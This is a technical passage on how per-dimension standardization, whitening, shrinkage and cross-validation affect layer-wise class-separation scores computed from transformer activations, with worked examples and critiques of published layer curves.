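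Newer models have outlier dimensions too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* found a handful of dimensions one to two orders of magnitude above the median in every transformer it examined. The outliers' share of the squared length varies widely over that range. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, five coordinates that are 10 times as large as the rest account for 11% of the squared length, but five that are 100 times as large account for 92%.

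Direct comparisons don't always show a benefit from standardizing. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured the effect of part of speech at the deepest layer of three models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The effect was 0.074, 0.068 and 0.051 on raw activations, and 0.072, 0.066 and 0.050 on standardized ones. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) lists nineteen text encoders, and in several of them the largest dimension holds only 0.2% of the variance. One of these, multilingual-E5-large, has an average cosine of 0.707 between random pairs, so a high average cosine doesn't prove that a few dimensions dominate the variance. Researchers can check for that directly by listing the variance of each dimension.

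The problem also doesn't always get worse in late layers. In RoBERTa, one dimension already accounts for 85% of the average cosine at layer 1. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that cosines between random words in Llama models jump at the second layer, stay fairly stable through the middle and usually rise again towards the end. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* compared the last tokens of different prompts and found no marked trend across layers, with average cosines around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral and 0.8 for Pythia. That comparison left out the last layer, where *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* finds that outlier dimensions are most common. Most of the last-layer outliers in Pythia-12B aren't outliers in earlier layers, so each layer needs its own standard deviations.

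Correcting the cosines doesn't always remove a late decline in information about word meaning either. According to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that this information peaks around layers 6 to 8 of 32 in Llama-2, even after they corrected the cosines for high baseline similarity. They tested whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, which is a different task from rating pairs of words, and their correction may differ from standardization.

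### What standardization does to a separation score

Take two classes of equal size. Let $\delta_j$ be the difference between the class means in dimension $j$ and $w_j^2$ the average variance within the classes. The variance over all examples together is then

$$\sigma_j^2 = w_j^2 + \tfrac14\delta_j^2,$$

and the class explains the share $r_j = \delta_j^2/(4\sigma_j^2)$ of it. On raw activations, the share of the total variance that lies between the classes is

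$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,S_b}{\mathrm{tr}\,S_b + \mathrm{tr}\,S_w} = \sum_j \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k\sigma_k^2}\; r_j ,$$

an average of the $r_j$ that weights each dimension by its variance. After standardization, all the variances equal 1 and the share becomes the plain average $\bar r = \frac1d\sum_j r_j$.

The other distance-based scores follow from this average:

$$D = 2\sqrt{d\,\bar r}, \qquad S = 2\sqrt{\frac{\bar r}{1-\bar r}} .$$

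After standardization, the raw and scaled centroid distances both increase with $\bar r$, so they rank layers identically. This removes the main defect of the raw distance. Standardization doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance or an unpenalized probe's score.

In the earlier example with 100 dimensions and a class difference of 2 along one of them, a single noisy dimension lowered $S$ on raw activations from 0.2 to 0.063. On standardized activations, $r_j$ is 0.5 for the class dimension and 0 for the rest, so $S$ is 0.14 whether or not one dimension is noisy. Standardization also reduces the separation that appears by chance. When the classes have the same distribution and the same dimension is noisy, $S$ exceeds 0.17 in one sample out of twenty on raw activations. On standardized activations, that threshold is about 0.10.

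### Saturation when the classes are far apart

In the example, standardization lowered $S$ from 0.2 to 0.14 even when all the variances within the classes were equal. This happened because $\sigma_j$ includes the class difference, so dividing by it shrinks a dimension more if the classes differ there. If $t_j = \delta_j/w_j$ is the difference in within-class standard deviations, the standardized difference is

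$$\frac{\delta_j}{\sigma_j} = \frac{t_j}{\sqrt{1 + t_j^2/4}} ,$$

which can never exceed 2 for balanced classes. True differences of 1, 4 and 10 become 0.89, 1.79 and 1.96. With 90% of the examples in one class, the limit rises to 3.3, so the class proportions also affect the result.

The effect of standardization on a ratio score depends on how evenly the separation is spread across dimensions. If $t_j$ is the same in every dimension, standardization shrinks the spread within the classes by the same factor as the difference between them, so $S$ doesn't change. Standardization causes problems when the classes differ in only some dimensions. The table assumes that they differ in 5% of dimensions, by the same $t$ in each.

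| True difference $t$ | Standardized difference | $S$, dividing by $\sigma_j$ | $S$, dividing by $w_j$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 1.79 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1.96 | 0.45 | 2.24 |

Suppose the three rows are successive layers. With pooled standardization, which divides by $\sigma_j$, the curve looks almost flat after the second layer, although the true difference grows by a factor of 2.5.

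Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, prove a related result about a score that was meant to ignore class separation. TopoSteer chooses the layers at which to steer a model. For each pair of contrasting examples, it takes the difference between their standardized activations. The score $\mathcal L$ is the length of the minimum spanning tree of these differences, which is the shortest network of straight links that connects them all. Adding the same vector to every difference leaves $\mathcal L$ unchanged, so the average difference between the classes shouldn't matter.

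It does matter, because the class difference is part of $\sigma_j$. Let $\rho_j = \delta_j^2/(4w_j^2)$, which is the same as $t_j^2/4$. Let $H$ be the set of pair differences after subtracting their average and dividing each dimension by $w_j$. Proposition 1 states that

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L(H\Lambda), \qquad \Lambda = \mathrm{diag}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho_j}}\right).$$

Dividing by $\sigma_j$ is the same as dividing by $w_j$ and then by $\sqrt{1+\rho_j}$. A larger $\rho_j$ therefore moves the points closer together along dimension $j$, so the tree can't get longer. If every $\rho_j$ equals $\rho$, the length is $\mathcal L(H)/\sqrt{1+\rho}$. For example, at $t = 4$, $\rho = 4$ and the tree has only 45% of the length it would have without the class difference. TopoSteer ranks layers with longer trees higher, so it can rank a layer lower merely because its classes are further apart.

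As a remedy, Nguyen and colleagues propose within-class standardization, which divides each dimension by $w_j$ instead of $\sigma_j$. It uses the same recorded activations, so it takes almost no extra compute. They kept pooled standardization in their experiments to allow a fair comparison with an earlier method, and left open how much switching would change the rankings.

Within-class standardization isn't always preferable for a ratio score. It makes $S^2$ the average of $t_j^2$ over the dimensions, and each $t_j^2$ can be arbitrarily large. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, one dimension with $t_j = 50$ adds 2.5 to $S^2$, even if the other 999 contain no class difference. Pooled standardization limits each dimension's contribution to $\bar r$ to 0.001 in the same model. It is better for measuring how widely a difference is spread over the dimensions, while within-class standardization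 is better for tracking how large the difference becomes.

### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough?*, built pooled standardization into a score for comparing the layers of a neural network. They standardize each dimension, multiply by one half, and compute the mean Euclidean distance between pairs of examples from the same class and from different classes. For two classes, the generalized discrimination value (GDV) is

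$$\mathrm{GDV} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left[\tfrac12\left(\bar d_A + \bar d_B\right) - \bar d_{AB}\right].$$

Here $\bar d_A$ and $\bar d_B$ are the mean distances within classes A and B, and $\bar d_{AB}$ is the mean distance between the two classes. The value is about 0 when the labels are randomly shuffled, and more negative values mean better separation.

The GDV turns out to be close to a function of $\bar r$. In many dimensions, distances usually vary little around their typical value, and for two classes of equal size this gives

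$$\mathrm{GDV} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1-\bar r}{2}} - \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar r}{2}} \approx -0.71\,\bar r ,$$

where the last step is for small $\bar r$. The approximation works surprisingly well even in two dimensions. Schilling and colleagues report −0.72 for two tight clusters and −0.14 for two overlapping ones, and the formula gives −0.70 and −0.14. A GDV curve should therefore have nearly the same peaks as a curve of $S$ on standardized activations, turned upside down. One advantage over $S$ is that it averages over pairs of different examples, so sampling error doesn't push it away from zero when the classes are identical.

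The GDV also saturates, with a limit of −1 for two classes of equal size. For four equal classes, perfect separation gives at best −0.82, so values for different numbers of classes aren't fully comparable. Schilling and colleagues claim that the score doesn't depend on the number of dimensions either, but they tested this by copying existing coordinates. Adding as many unrelated dimensions as there already are would halve $\bar r$. The number of dimensions hardly matters within one transformer, because its layers all have the same width.

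*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the GDV to compare four sentence patterns across BERT's layers. The GDV falls sharply after layer 1, reaches its minimum of about −0.072 at layer 4, then becomes slightly less negative before levelling off. If the classes are equally large, −0.072 means that the sentence pattern explains about 15% of the variance of an average dimension. The paper calls layer 4 the point of optimal linear separability, which goes beyond what the score measures. The GDV can weaken because the class difference becomes concentrated in fewer dimensions, even though a linear classifier needs only a few good ones.

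Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, computed both kinds of score to compare ordinary text with simple equations in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the last token. In Gemma, their main example, a linear classifier reached 100% accuracy at every layer after the embedding. The GDV, which they added to measure how far apart the clusters are, was negative for most pairs of datasets and layers. The classes differ in many ways besides arithmetic, so these results are more informative about the measures than about how a model calculates.

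### Dimensions that hardly vary

One objection is that standardization enlarges small dimensions as well as shrinking large ones. Suppose a layer has 1,000 dimensions, of which 100 vary noticeably and the class explains 20% of the variance in each of those. The other 900 are nearly constant and unrelated to the class. On raw activations, $S$ is 1. After standardization, $\bar r$ is only 0.02 and $S$ falls to 0.29. If 500 of the 1,000 dimensions at another layer vary in the same way, $S$ is still 1 on raw activations but 0.67 after standardization. The standardized curve therefore rises between the two layers because more dimensions vary, even though the raw score stays the same.

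Numerical rounding can make this worse. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values between 128 and 256 are 1 apart. If a coordinate has a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of 0.3, most of its recorded variation is rounding error, and standardization would scale that error up to match the variation in every other coordinate.

A dimension with small variance can still be useful, since the next sublayer's weights can amplify it. Researchers can also limit how much standardizing inflates such dimensions by adding a fixed fraction of the layer's median standard deviation to each $\sigma_j$ before dividing.

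*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that standardization removes the bias that a shared offset adds to cosines, but that in high dimensions the remaining cosines cluster around zero. With 4,096 independent dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.016. If the class explains 1% of the variance, pairs from the same class average about 0.01 and pairs from different classes about −0.01. Single pairs are therefore hard to interpret, but a separation score can still detect the difference because it averages over many pairs.

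### The choice of reference texts

The mean and standard deviation of a dimension depend on which examples are included. If one token in 128 has the value 1,000 in some dimension, and the others average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the overall standard deviation is 88. Dividing by 88 leaves almost no variation among the other 127 tokens. Leaving out the token with the value 1,000 would give that dimension the same weight as any other.

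*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) averaged activations over all tokens and found that almost any two words had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 in its causal models, which process text from left to right. This happened because one early token dominated the average, and the study excluded that token from its analysis. Standardizing the averages afterwards wouldn't fully fix the problem, because the early token's variation would still be mixed into every average.

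Timkey and van Schijndel standardize with statistics from a corpus of general text, while TopoSteer and the GDV use statistics from the labelled examples they score. Corpus statistics largely avoid saturation, because the difference between two particular classes usually contributes little to the variance of ordinary text. But they may fit the labelled examples poorly. A dimension that varies greatly between ordinary tokens may hardly vary at the last token of a fixed template, and would then have almost no weight in the score. Using the same texts and token positions at every layer at least prevents changes in the reference set from producing a trend across layers.

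### Dependence on the coordinate axes

The most fundamental objection is that standardization makes $S$ depend on the choice of coordinate axes. If two dimensions have within-class variances of 1 and 901, and the classes differ by 2 along the first, $S$ is 0.07 on raw activations and 1.15 after standardization. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees doesn't change the geometry of the activations, but it gives both coordinates the same variance and half of the squared class difference. Standardization then divides both by the same number, so $S$ stays at 0.07.

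In theory, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) explain in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that every sublayer reads from and writes to the stream through a learned matrix, so one could rotate the stream and adjust those matrices without changing what the model computes, apart from a small complication in LayerNorm. Large features should then be spread over many coordinates.

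Elhage and colleagues examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. They also measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. Kurtosis across the coordinates of a token's activation was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. The outliers therefore line up with individual dimensions, so standardizing each dimension can shrink them.

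This alignment seems to be a side effect of training. Elhage and colleagues trained another model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the sublayers. It performed essentially as well as the original, but its residual stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, while the sublayers' own coordinates still had heavy tails. Standardizing the stream's coordinates would do little in that model, because each outlier is spread over many of them. After testing a modified LayerNorm and the effects of numerical precision, Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that the most likely cause of the alignment is the Adam optimizer, which scales its updates separately for each weight.

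For models trained in the usual way, the alignment makes standardization a reasonable correction for outlier dimensions. It doesn't equalize all directions, since dimensions with variance 1 can still be strongly correlated. The GDV has the same limitation. When Schilling and colleagues applied random linear maps to 10,000 artificial datasets with an average GDV of −0.115, a dataset's GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction. An invertible linear map doesn't change whether a flat boundary can separate the classes.

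## The case for whitening each layer

If the question is only whether a linear classifier could tell the classes apart, a score should not change when an invertible linear map is applied to the activations. The Mahalanobis distance has this property, and so do distances between activations after whitening, which gives every direction the same variance.

In practice, however, trained readers respond to the size of a direction. Kornblith and colleagues point out that gradient descent learns first along the directions with the largest variance. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) gives the formula for a linear model with squared error. After training time $t$, the weight along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has covered a share $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$ of the way to its final value. When a direction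 with $\lambda = 1$ has covered 99%, one with $\lambda = 0.01$ has covered only 5%. Whitening removes this difference in speed, which hurts if the large directions hold the signal and the small ones mostly noise. A whitened curve describes separation for an ideal linear reader, which the next sublayer may not be.

### Total and within-class whitening

Let $T$ be the covariance matrix of all the activations at a layer, with its eigenvectors in the columns of $U$ and its eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. If $T$ is invertible, the map

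$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,U^\top (h - m)$$

gives the activations the identity matrix as covariance. Other whitening maps for the same data differ from this one only by a rotation, so they all produce the same distances.

The total covariance includes the difference between the classes. With two classes of equal size, $\Delta = m_A - m_B$ and within-class covariance $\Sigma$, it is $T = \Sigma + \tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$. The distance between the whitened class means then works out as

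$$\lVert \bar z_A - \bar z_B\rVert = \frac{M}{\sqrt{1 + M^2/4}},$$

where $M$ is the Mahalanobis distance. This can't exceed 2, so it saturates in the same way as pooled standardization. It still ranks layers in the same order as $M$.

Total whitening makes ratio scores very small because it gives all $d$ directions equal variance, while the class difference lies along only one. The scaled centroid distance $S$ is therefore at most $2/\sqrt{d-1}$, or 0.031 in 4,096 dimensions, even for classes that a linear classifier can separate perfectly.

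Within-class whitening uses $\Sigma$ instead of $T$. The distance between the class means then equals $M$, which has no upper limit, and $S$ equals $M/\sqrt d$. Assigning each activation to the nearer class mean in this space is linear discriminant analysis, whose weights in the original coordinates are $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$. No classifier is more accurate when the classes are Gaussian with equal sizes and equal covariance.

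### When the trace Fisher ratio is a fair substitute

The trace Fisher ratio needs no matrix inversion, and it ranks layers as $M$ does when the within-class variance at each layer is the same in every direction, a condition from *Emotion2Skill*. For two classes, a weaker condition is enough. If the class difference lies along one principal axis, which holds a share $v$ of the within-class variance, then $M^2 = S^2/v$, and the two scores rank the layers identically as long as $v$ is constant across layers. If $v$ falls from 1% to 0.25% between two layers while $S$ stays the same, $M$ doubles.

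*Emotion2Skill* supports its assumption by reporting that the within-class covariance measured at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B differs from a multiple of the identity by less than 12% of its own size. This can't be true of the full covariance of the story activations. The study averages each of 2,700 stories into one vector and has 27 emotion classes, so at least 1,423 of the 4,096 eigenvalues are zero. Those zeros alone make the deviation at least 59%. The 12% figure may instead refer to the 27-dimensional space of emotion scores.

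The layer comparison in *Emotion2Skill* shows that the ratio can misrank layers. Layer 20 has a higher ratio than layer 22 (1.52 against 1.21) but lower classification accuracy (21.7% against 30.5%). Both measures peak at layer 24. The classifier picks the emotion direction with the highest cosine, so it isn't the best possible linear classifier, and we can't tell from this comparison which of the two layers has the larger $M$. *Emotion2Skill* sensibly chooses its layer by validation accuracy and treats the ratio as a diagnostic.

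### The law of data separation

The best-known layer curve of roughly this kind comes from He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*. They measure "separation fuzziness", which falls as the classes separate:

$$F = \mathrm{tr}\left(S_w S_b^{+}\right).$$

Here $S_b^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose inverse of $S_b$, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that works when a matrix lacks full rank. With $K$ classes, $S_b$ has rank at most $K-1$. The formula in effect whitens the class means, then adds up the within-class variance in the directions they span.

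He and Su claim that each layer of a well-trained classifier multiplies $F$ by the same factor $\rho < 1$, so $F_\ell \approx \rho^\ell F_0$ and $\log F$ falls linearly with depth. Their main tests use feedforward networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, mostly 100 units wide, trained on 1,000 small images of clothing in ten classes. The correlation between $\log F$ and layer number is between −0.997 and −1.000. In one 20-layer network $\rho$ is 0.818, which halves $F$ about every three and a half layers. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same factor doesn't change $F$, so growth in activation norms can't have produced this linear fall.

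However, the correlations overstate how closely a typical network follows the law, because He and Su trained with five or seven learning rates for each setting and kept the model that fitted best. The law also holds less clearly on test images and in an 18-layer residual network, and it generally isn't clear without batch normalization, which standardizes each unit during training. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) treats equal contributions to separation from every layer as one case among several. More nonlinearity increases the deep layers' share, and more noise in training increases the shallow layers' share.

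$F$ is also not a fully whitened score. For two equal classes it reduces to

$$F = \frac{4\,\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert^4} = \frac{4}{u^2},$$

where $u$ is the gap between the class means divided by the standard deviation along the line that joins them. A linear reader can do better than $u$ suggests by using other directions to cancel noise. Take two uncorrelated dimensions with variance 1 and a class difference of 2 along the first, so that $M = 2$ and $F = 1$. Adding three times the second coordinate to the first is an invertible map, and $M$ stays at 2. But the variance along the class line rises to 10, and so does $F$. He and Su describe the fuzziness as roughly unchanged by linear transformations, which isn't true of every such map.

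Deep linear networks show why whitening matters. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) replaces the Moore–Penrose inverse with division by the trace of the between-class covariance, which gives the reciprocal of the trace Fisher ratio. It proves that this measure falls at least geometrically across the layers. But each layer of such a network is a matrix, and if the matrices are invertible, a linear classifier can separate the classes equally well at every layer. The Mahalanobis distance therefore stays constant while the trace Fisher ratio improves. Both results are correct, because the network is compressing each class around its mean, which helps methods based on distance but not linear classifiers.

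The law, at least in its original form, does not hold for language models. He and Su fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of 1,000 sentences and found no straight line, whether they used the first token's activation or the average over all tokens. They suggest that BERT's layers learn features of tokens more than of whole sentences.

In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, He and Su (2024) revisited the question, treating the next token as the class. In GPT-2 XL, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and two non-transformer models, fuzziness decreases with depth but follows no clear law. They attribute the lack of a clear law to vocabularies larger than the number of dimensions, and to near-identical contexts followed by different tokens.

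They then changed the measure. Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and they predict the next token's number from the activation by least squares. The prediction residual is the share of variance that the regression leaves unexplained, $1 - R^2$. Least squares can undo any invertible linear map, so this is a whitened score in the full sense. If the target were one of two equally frequent class labels, the residual would be

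$$1 - R^2 = \frac{4}{4 + M^2},$$

which is the Mahalanobis distance in another unit.

The logarithm of this residual falls in a nearly straight line across the layers of more than a dozen language models, and He and Su report correlations between −0.983 and −0.997. As the algebra predicts, standardizing each dimension over the examples makes no difference, but normalizing each token does, because it isn't a linear map. The line is noisier without that normalization.

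The line's meaning is less clear. For each model, He and Su generally used whichever of eight text collections gave the strongest correlation. In GPT-1, the residual shrinks by a factor of only 0.993 per layer, or about 7% from the first layer to the twelfth. Over so small a range, shrinking by a constant factor looks the same as shrinking by a constant amount. The vocabulary number is also an odd target, since tokens with neighbouring numbers needn't have related meanings. When He and Su shuffled the numbering, the law became unclear, so it depends partly on how the tokenizer orders its vocabulary. The law therefore gives little reason to expect a straight line for true and false statements.

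### Fewer examples than dimensions

The main practical problem with whitening is that studies of concepts often have a few hundred examples and several thousand dimensions. Suppose there are $N$ examples in $d$ dimensions, with $N \le d$, and let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the centered activations. If the examples are in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), $X$ has rank $N-1$. Its singular value decomposition is $X = Q R V^\top$, where $Q$ has $N-1$ orthonormal columns, all orthogonal to the all-ones vector.

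Whitening within the directions that the data span replaces every singular value in $R$ by $\sqrt{N-1}$, so the whitened activations are $Z = \sqrt{N-1}\,Q$. The inner products between examples are therefore

$$ZZ^\top = (N-1)\,QQ^\top = (N-1)\left(I - \tfrac1N\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\right).$$

Nothing in the last expression depends on the activations. For two different examples $i$ and $j$,

$$\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 = 2(N-1)\left(1 - \tfrac1N\right) + \tfrac{2(N-1)}{N} = 2(N-1).$$

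Whitening has put every example at the same distance from every other. With three examples, it turns any triangle they form into an equilateral one.

Take 500 prompts, 250 per class, in a model with 4,096 dimensions. These are the results at every layer, for any category and even for random labels:

| Measure after total whitening | Value |
|---|---|
| Squared distance between any two examples | 998 |
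| Silhouette | 0 |
| Distance between class means | 2.00 |
| Scaled centroid distance $S$ | 0.09 |

The distance between the class means is at its upper limit, as if the classes were perfectly separate, but the silhouette is 0, as if they were identical.

Within-class methods have the opposite problem. The 500 centered examples span 499 dimensions, but the within-class covariance has rank 498. Along the one remaining direction, all class A examples project to one point and all class B examples to another. A linear discriminant that uses this direction classifies its training data perfectly at every layer, again for any labels. Replacing $\Sigma^{-1}$ with the Moore–Penrose inverse doesn't help, because that inverse gives this direction zero weight.

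*High dimensionality* (2019) shows how to define the Mahalanobis distance when variables outnumber the $N$ observations, by replacing them with $N-1$ new variables that lose no information. Wadia and colleagues show that, in the same setting, whitening uncentered data makes all examples orthogonal. They also prove that if the whitening map uses the test examples as well as the training examples, the whitened inputs provide no information about the trained model's test predictions. The proof applies to models whose first layer is fully connected and starts with randomly oriented weights. If the map uses only the training examples, some information survives, because a test example can still resemble some training examples more than others.

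Using a different estimator of the covariance doesn't solve the problem. *Generalized implementation of invariant coordinate selection with positive semi-definite scatter matrices* (2024) cites a theorem by Tyler that, for data in general position, any estimator is proportional to the ordinary covariance matrix if it ignores the order of the examples and transforms along with the data under invertible linear maps.

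Kornblith and colleagues prove that any similarity measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives the same result for all full-rank representations at least as wide as the number of examples. The same reasoning applies to separation scores. An invertible linear map and a shift can turn any $d+1$ points in general position into any other $d+1$ such points. With that many examples or fewer, any score unaffected by these changes must therefore take the same value for every layer, however the score is defined. In 4,096 dimensions, such a score can depend on the activations only if there are at least 4,098 examples.

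This also applies to held-out accuracy when the training and test examples are counted together. An unpenalized probe on 500 prompts can still beat chance, but only because training picks one of the many boundaries that separate the training examples perfectly, and that choice depends on the directions in which activations are large. With few examples, a useful score has to give up some of the invariance that motivated whitening.

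The fuzziness $F$ doesn't require inverting a large matrix, so it doesn't collapse, but it is also misleading when there are few examples. For two identical classes with equal variance in all directions, $F$ is about $2n/d$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class and $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 250 examples per class in 4,096 dimensions, $F$ is about 0.12, which would normally mean a gap of 5.7 standard deviations.

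### Principal components, shrinkage and cross-validation

Having more examples than dimensions ends the collapse, but the estimate can remain poor. For Gaussian classes with equal covariance, the expected value of the estimated squared distance is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\hat M^2\right] = \frac{N-2}{N-d-3}\left(M^2 + \frac{2d}{n}\right).$$

With 10,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions, two identical classes appear about 1.7 standard deviations apart, which would suggest an accuracy of 80%. Apart from $M$, the error depends only on $N$, $n$ and $d$, so it is the same function of $M$ at every layer and shouldn't reorder the layers on average. One can also solve the formula for $M^2$.

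A common remedy is to keep only the first $k$ principal components at each layer and whiten those. With 500 examples, two classes with identical distributions appear about 0.3 standard deviations apart when $k = 10$ and about 0.7 when $k = 50$. Multiplying all activations by the same factor doesn't change which components come first, but a general linear map can. Full invariance to linear maps therefore holds only if the retained subspace stays the same, as Kornblith and colleagues note for a similar method.

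Dropping components also assumes that the class difference lies along directions of large variance. In the earlier example with 100 dimensions, one unrelated dimension has variance 901 and the class dimension is among the other 99. A rule that keeps enough components for 90% of the variance would keep only the unrelated dimension. The rule can also keep different numbers of components at different layers, which changes the sampling error from layer to layer. A fixed $k$ avoids this second problem.

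Shrinkage keeps all the directions and pulls their variances towards the average:

$$\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\Sigma + \alpha\,\bar v\,I, \qquad \bar v = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma}{d}.$$

For any $\alpha$ above 0, the matrix is invertible even with few examples. The resulting distance is the Mahalanobis distance $M$ at $\alpha = 0$ and exactly $\sqrt d$ times the scaled centroid distance $S$ at $\alpha = 1$. The value of $\alpha$ determines how much the score depends on the measured differences in variance between directions.

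Unlike a fixed $\varepsilon$ on the diagonal, shrinkage towards the average variance keeps the score independent of scale. To see how much a fixed $\varepsilon$ can matter, take a class difference of 2 along an axis with variance 1, and let $\varepsilon = 1$. The distance is

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+1}} \approx 1.41 .$$

If everything then grows by a factor of 8.3, as in GPT-2 XL, it becomes

$$\frac{2\cdot 8.3}{\sqrt{8.3^2 + 1}} \approx 1.99 ,$$

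although the true value is 2 in both cases.

A very small fixed $\varepsilon$ distorts the score even more when examples are few. Let $g$ be the gap between the classes along a direction with no within-class variance. That direction contributes $g^2/\varepsilon$ to the squared distance and soon outweighs all the others. The score is then approximately $g/\sqrt\varepsilon$, and since $g$ grows with the activations, the whitened curve rises with scale just as a raw distance does.

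Shrinkage towards the average variance is still sensitive to outlier dimensions, because they raise the average. In the example with 100 dimensions of variance 1, shrinkage with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives the correct distance of 2. When the variance of the unrelated dimension reaches 901, $\bar v$ is 10 and the distance drops to $2/\sqrt{1.9} \approx 1.45$. This loss is much smaller than the loss in $S$, which falls by more than two thirds. Using the median variance in place of $\bar v$ would largely prevent the loss in distance.

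Neither shrinkage nor a smaller number of components removes the upward push from sampling error. Neuroscientists, who face the same problem when they compare patterns of brain activity, use a cross-validated Mahalanobis distance. They split the examples into two halves, compute the difference between class means in each, and multiply the two:

$$\hat M^2_{\mathrm{cv}} = \hat\Delta_1^\top\,\hat\Sigma^{-1}\,\hat\Delta_2 .$$

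The errors in $\hat\Delta_1$ and $\hat\Delta_2$ are independent, so they cancel on average, provided that $\hat\Sigma$ comes from the first half or from separate data. If the classes are identical, the estimate has an expected value of zero, so single estimates can be negative. Averaging over several splits makes the result more stable. With matched pairs of texts, both members of a pair should go into the same half, because their shared topic would otherwise make the errors dependent.

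Cross-validation still needs a shrunken or reduced covariance. If it is applied to 500 prompts after total whitening in 4,096 dimensions, the product of the two differences is exactly zero at every layer, which removes any real separation along with the false one.

### One fixed metric for all layers

Instead of estimating a covariance at each layer, one can take a single metric from the model's weights. Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch proposed one in 2024 based on the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector $\gamma_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. Let $G$ be the covariance matrix of these vectors over the vocabulary. The squared distance between two class means is then

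$$\Delta^\top G\,\Delta = \mathrm{Var}_w\left(\gamma_w\cdot\Delta\right).$$

The product $\gamma_w\cdot\Delta$ is the change in word $w$'s score when the activation moves by $\Delta$. The distance is therefore large if moving from one class mean to the other raises some words' scores much more than others'. Park and colleagues whiten the word vectors with $G^{-1}$. Activations need $G$ instead, because stretching the activations means shrinking the word vectors to keep their products the same. With this pairing, the distance doesn't depend on the coordinates used for the last layer.

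The metric requires no labelled examples, so it can't collapse when they are few. It also weights the directions identically at every layer, which rules out trends caused by a changing covariance estimate. It doesn't remove a common scale factor, since $\Delta$ still grows with the activations. Dividing by the spread in the same metric does:

$$S_G = \sqrt{\frac{\Delta^\top G\,\Delta}{\mathrm{tr}(G\Sigma)}} .$$

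Park and colleagues justify their metric by assuming that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are uncorrelated over the vocabulary and should be at right angles. Using the metric at every layer also requires the stronger assumption that a direction means the same thing in the middle of the network as it does just before the output.

That assumption is doubtful for early layers, because later sublayers read the stream through their own weights and may use directions that the unembedding ignores. A class difference along such a direction does not contribute to $S_G$ until some sublayer converts it into one that affects the word scores. $S_G$ then rises at that sublayer, even if a linear classifier could separate the classes ten layers earlier. That rise is the relevant event for someone studying when a category starts to directly affect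 the next word.

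## Which trends across layers change with the normalization

Most published layer curves use activations prepared in only one way, so it is often unclear whether another preparation would have given the same shape. In *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*, Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) computed curves from the same Gemma-3-27B activations with and without token normalization. The model has 62 layers. With three of their four distance measures, the best layer was 21 on raw activations and 35 after token normalization.

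### Eight curves from one model

Zhu and colleagues looked for the layer that best distinguishes three groups of depressive symptoms. They took 51 short descriptions from six clinical sources: 19 of mood, 24 of bodily symptoms such as poor sleep, and 8 of suicidality. In a pilot run, the excerpts from one source had stood apart from the rest because they were bullet lists, so they had a language model rewrite all the texts as third-person prose. They recorded the residual stream at the input embeddings and after each layer, 63 points in all, and discarded the marker token that opens every text.

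Zhu and colleagues treated each excerpt as a set of token vectors and measured the distance between two such sets in four ways. The first two are the Euclidean distance and the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the excerpts' average token vectors. The Earth Mover's distance is the smallest average distance that one excerpt's tokens must move to match the other's. The energy distance is twice the average distance between tokens of different excerpts, minus the average distance between tokens within each excerpt. They computed all four on raw activations and again on activations scaled to unit length, which gives eight curves.

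To get a separation score from these distances, they used PERMANOVA, a form of analysis of variance that needs only the distance $d_{ij}$ between each pair of examples. For $N$ examples in $g$ groups of sizes $n_k$, the standard calculation is

$$SS_T = \frac1N\sum_{i<j} d_{ij}^2, \qquad SS_W = \sum_k \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{\substack{i<j\\ i,j\in k}} d_{ij}^2, \qquad \text{pseudo-}F = \frac{(SS_T - SS_W)/(g-1)}{SS_W/(N-g)} .$$

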